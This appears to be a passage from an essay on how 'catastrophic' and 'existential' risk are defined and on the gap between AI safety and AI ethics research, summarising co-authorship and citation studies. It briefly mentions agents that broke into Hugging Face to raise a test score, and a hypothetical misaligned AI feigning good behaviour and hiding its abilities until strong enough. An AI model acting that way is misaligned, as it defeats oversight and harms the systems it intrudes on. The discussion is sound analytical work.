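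People who worry about extinction have argued among themselves about the word "catastrophic". In one online exchange, a participant preferred to talk about avoiding catastrophe because it sounds more plausible and doesn't require anyone to prove that AI could kill everybody. It also avoids the common mistake of treating every existential catastrophe as extinction, when some would leave survivors. The participant accepted that this wording might lead listeners to underestimate the danger.

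Another participant called this obfuscation, because a bank losing $500 million is also a catastrophe but is nothing like the end of humanity. California's law would exclude that loss, but it uses the same term for a risk to 51 people and a risk to eight billion.

Grouping disasters of very different sizes in one category can make progress hard to measure. Suppose that 100 different AI disasters are equally likely, and that 99 of them would kill 51 people each while the other would kill everyone. A government that ruled out the 99 could truthfully say it had cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by 99%, even though it had prevented only 5,049 of about eight billion possible deaths.

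The defender of "catastrophic" argued that an AI that can't cause a $500 million disaster probably can't take over the world either, so people who try to prevent smaller catastrophes are doing roughly the right work. The defender conceded that a misaligned AI might deliberately behave well until it was strong enough to win, leaving no small catastrophes to learn from. The critic added that an AI able to overthrow a civilisation may differ in kind from one that only causes it trouble.

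The agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't wait, but they wanted a better test score, so their behavior is little evidence of what an AI that wanted power would do. The possum objection is strongest against anyone who plans to wait for a small disaster before acting, and weaker against tests of what models can do, although a model hiding its intentions might also hide its abilities.

The critic also suspected that companies chose the milder word deliberately, and complained that Anthropic wrote about catastrophic risks but almost never about extinction. Anthropic's chief executive signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so the company has not hidden the possibility. Still, a reader who saw only the word "catastrophic" in a company's policy could easily think of an accident on the scale of a factory explosion.

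In another discussion, a participant expected "catastrophic risk" to become diluted as it grew popular, until people used it for events that kill dozens rather than millions or billions. American legislators have since used it in roughly that way. Something similar had already happened to "AI safety", which grew to include self-driving cars, and to "alignment", which some industry researchers use to mean making a model more knowledgeable. The same participant thought "existential risk" was less likely to be diluted, but Meredith Whittaker already calls some present harms existential.

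Andrew Critch, who devised the taxonomy of AI risks by accountability with Stuart Russell, chose the word "existential", which is stronger than "catastrophic". In *All of Andrew Critch's Comments + Replies*, Critch explains why a research agenda written with David Krueger is explicitly about "existential safety" and not "AI safety". Critch thinks these risks are not distant concerns that people can postpone, and that anyone can understand them without being a longtermist. Funders gave much the same reasons for dropping the word "long-term", but they replaced it with "catastrophic".

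One participant suggested at least putting "global" in front of "catastrophe." Another wanted a short term for both the deaths of more than a billion people and humanity's loss of control over its future. "Existential catastrophe" covers a permanent loss of control, but it may not cover a disaster that killed a billion people, because the seven billion survivors might well recover. No term in common use covers exactly those two outcomes, so people who care about both have to name each one.

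### Evaluating a risk and the politics of risk

Sætra and Danaher think people on each side often talk past one another because they are answering different questions. One is how likely and how bad a particular risk is, and the other is the political question of who gains or loses when people treat that risk as worth discussing. Suppose an engineer estimates how likely an AI takeover is, and a campaigner replies that raising the question helps AI companies. The campaigner hasn't disputed the estimate, so both could be right, but a better estimate wouldn't satisfy the campaigner.

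Sætra and Danaher would like both sides to borrow from corporate risk management. They imagine a chemical company in which one executive worries about spills and another about whether such a carbon-heavy business can survive. A sensible board would clean up the spills and also plan for a different business. The board can also recognise a risk without committing to spend much on it. It can tolerate the risk, reduce it, pass it to somebody else, such as an insurer, or stop the activity that causes it.

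A board can settle this kind of argument because it controls the budget, but nobody has that authority over all the researchers, charities and governments that deal with AI. Some people also reject the separation itself because they think choosing which risks to measure is already a political act, a view that Loi and colleagues come close to. Some critics don't want a joint effort at all. Emily Bender has said that people worried about existential risk are "not natural allies" of those concerned with present harms.

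Bengio tries to connect catastrophic risk with present harms by widening the definition of catastrophe. He places catastrophes on a spectrum of harms that also includes discrimination, and counts severe damage to human rights or democracy as catastrophic even if it doesn't kill a large share of humanity. He wants regulation that deals with all of these harms and puts human rights at its centre. He answers the charge that catastrophic risk distracts from present harms by arguing that the droughts climate change is already causing don't lead anyone to ignore future rises in sea level.

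He also thinks that protecting democracy makes an AI catastrophe less likely. An authoritarian government has few checks on its decisions, and its leaders might wrongly believe they would be safe from an AI disaster. Loi and colleagues accuse longtermists of neglecting a similar chain of events. A prominent signatory of the extinction statement and some of the harshest critics of such statements thus agree that weakening democracy could help bring about the worst outcomes.

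Bengio's spectrum addresses much of the complaint about false neutrality, but it lacks the clear line of a casualty threshold. A company can estimate whether its model might kill 50 people, but it would find it much harder to judge whether the model might severely hurt democracy, and critics would probably disagree with any answer it gave.

### How far apart the two fields are

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied which AI safety and ethics researchers write papers together. They used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers about safety or ethics among 102,329 from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of these papers, linking any two who had worked together.

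Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field. If two groups of similar size chose partners at random, the figure would be about 50%. They also looked at chains of co-authors, in which each person has written with the next. Chains of up to five links connected only 16.9% of the possible pairs of one safety author and one ethics author. When they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random among the authors, the figure rose moderately, to 21.5%.

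Their claim that contact between the fields depends on a few people needs qualifying. The best-connected 1% of authors appear on 58% of the shortest chains between safety and ethics authors, but the figure was still 52.9% when the labels were shuffled. A few prolific authors connect the whole network, and they aren't especially important to the links between safety and ethics. More than half of the 4,564 authors also had a mixed record, judging by the keywords in their papers, so the 83.1% figure overstates how distinct the two groups are.

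In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined what AI ethics and AI safety papers say about each other's field. They collected 1,775 ethics papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how directly it engages with the other field and one for how far it combines the two fields' ideas. These scores put each paper into one of four groups.

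| Way of engaging | What it means | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confrontation | Challenges or tries to discredit the other field | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Disengagement | Doesn't take up the other field's ideas | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Coexistence | Sets both fields' concerns side by side but avoids their disagreements | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | States the disagreements and works on a shared problem | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |

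Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour critical bridging but see some use in the other approaches. Confrontation can expose whose evidence a field takes seriously. Gebru and colleagues, for example, asked why the 2023 letter calling for a pause left out exploited workers. Disengagement lets people get on with technical work. Coexistence can build a broad coalition, which may be why that letter cited authors from both sides.

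The figure for disengagement overstates the split. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but the model could detect only that a paper didn't discuss the other field. A paper on how robots cope with unfamiliar surroundings counts as disengaged because it doesn't mention discrimination, though its authors may have had no reason to.

The scores are also rough. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves, and their initial agreement with the model was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the later figures overstate how closely their independent judgments matched the model's. The broad result would still hold despite many errors, since even if twice as many papers engaged closely, more than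 90% would be disengaged.

### Whether the word has crossed over

Terms for catastrophic risk have mostly stayed within the safety literature. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the words in titles and abstracts and found such terms only in safety papers, while words about injustice and racial disparity appeared only in ethics papers. Silva and Oduro found that only 8.8% of safety papers used any of the vocabulary of ethics.

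Researchers do discuss catastrophe when they write about the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to read the full text of the 163 papers not classed as disengaged. It found discussion of catastrophe in 26 of the 59 bridging papers, 14 of the 32 confrontational ones and 15 of the 72 coexisting ones. In much of this discussion, researchers question how others describe the danger. One paper, for example, challenges the assumption that a model trained with more computing power is necessarily more harmful. So some ethics researchers argue about catastrophe, but few use it to categorize their own work.

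Outright rejection was rare even in these arguments. Across all subjects, the model classified the 163 papers as endorsing a risk or remedy 71% of the time, accepting it with conditions 26% and rejecting it about 1%. Nobody checked these classifications independently, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest that people who read the other field's work mostly argue about conditions and priorities.

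Safety and ethics researchers could do much joint work without deciding whether discrimination is a catastrophe. For example, software that filters toxic language can wrongly penalise people who write in African American English. Silva and Oduro found several papers on this kind of problem, all published as ethics research even though the filters are safety measures. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend studying such conflicts between safeguards systematically. Roytburg and Miller propose a test that a model could pass only if it both resisted attempts to get around its safeguards and treated different groups fairly.

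Researchers may also agree more about severity than their papers suggest. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) asked 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics to rate four scenarios. Participants rated both biased decisions and human extinction as high risks, but thought biased decisions were more imminent. People with technical, social-science and governance backgrounds rated the seriousness of the risks similarly. Participants seem to have had no trouble separating how serious a risk is from when it might occur, which the terms "near-term" and "long-term" conflate.

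These participants are probably friendlier to both subjects than most researchers, because Bo and colleagues found them mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which tries to bring the fields together. Even in this group, technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than the others did. In interviews, one researcher said the conference's efforts to connect the fields "didn't quite work this year", and another said the safety groups "have money and presence".
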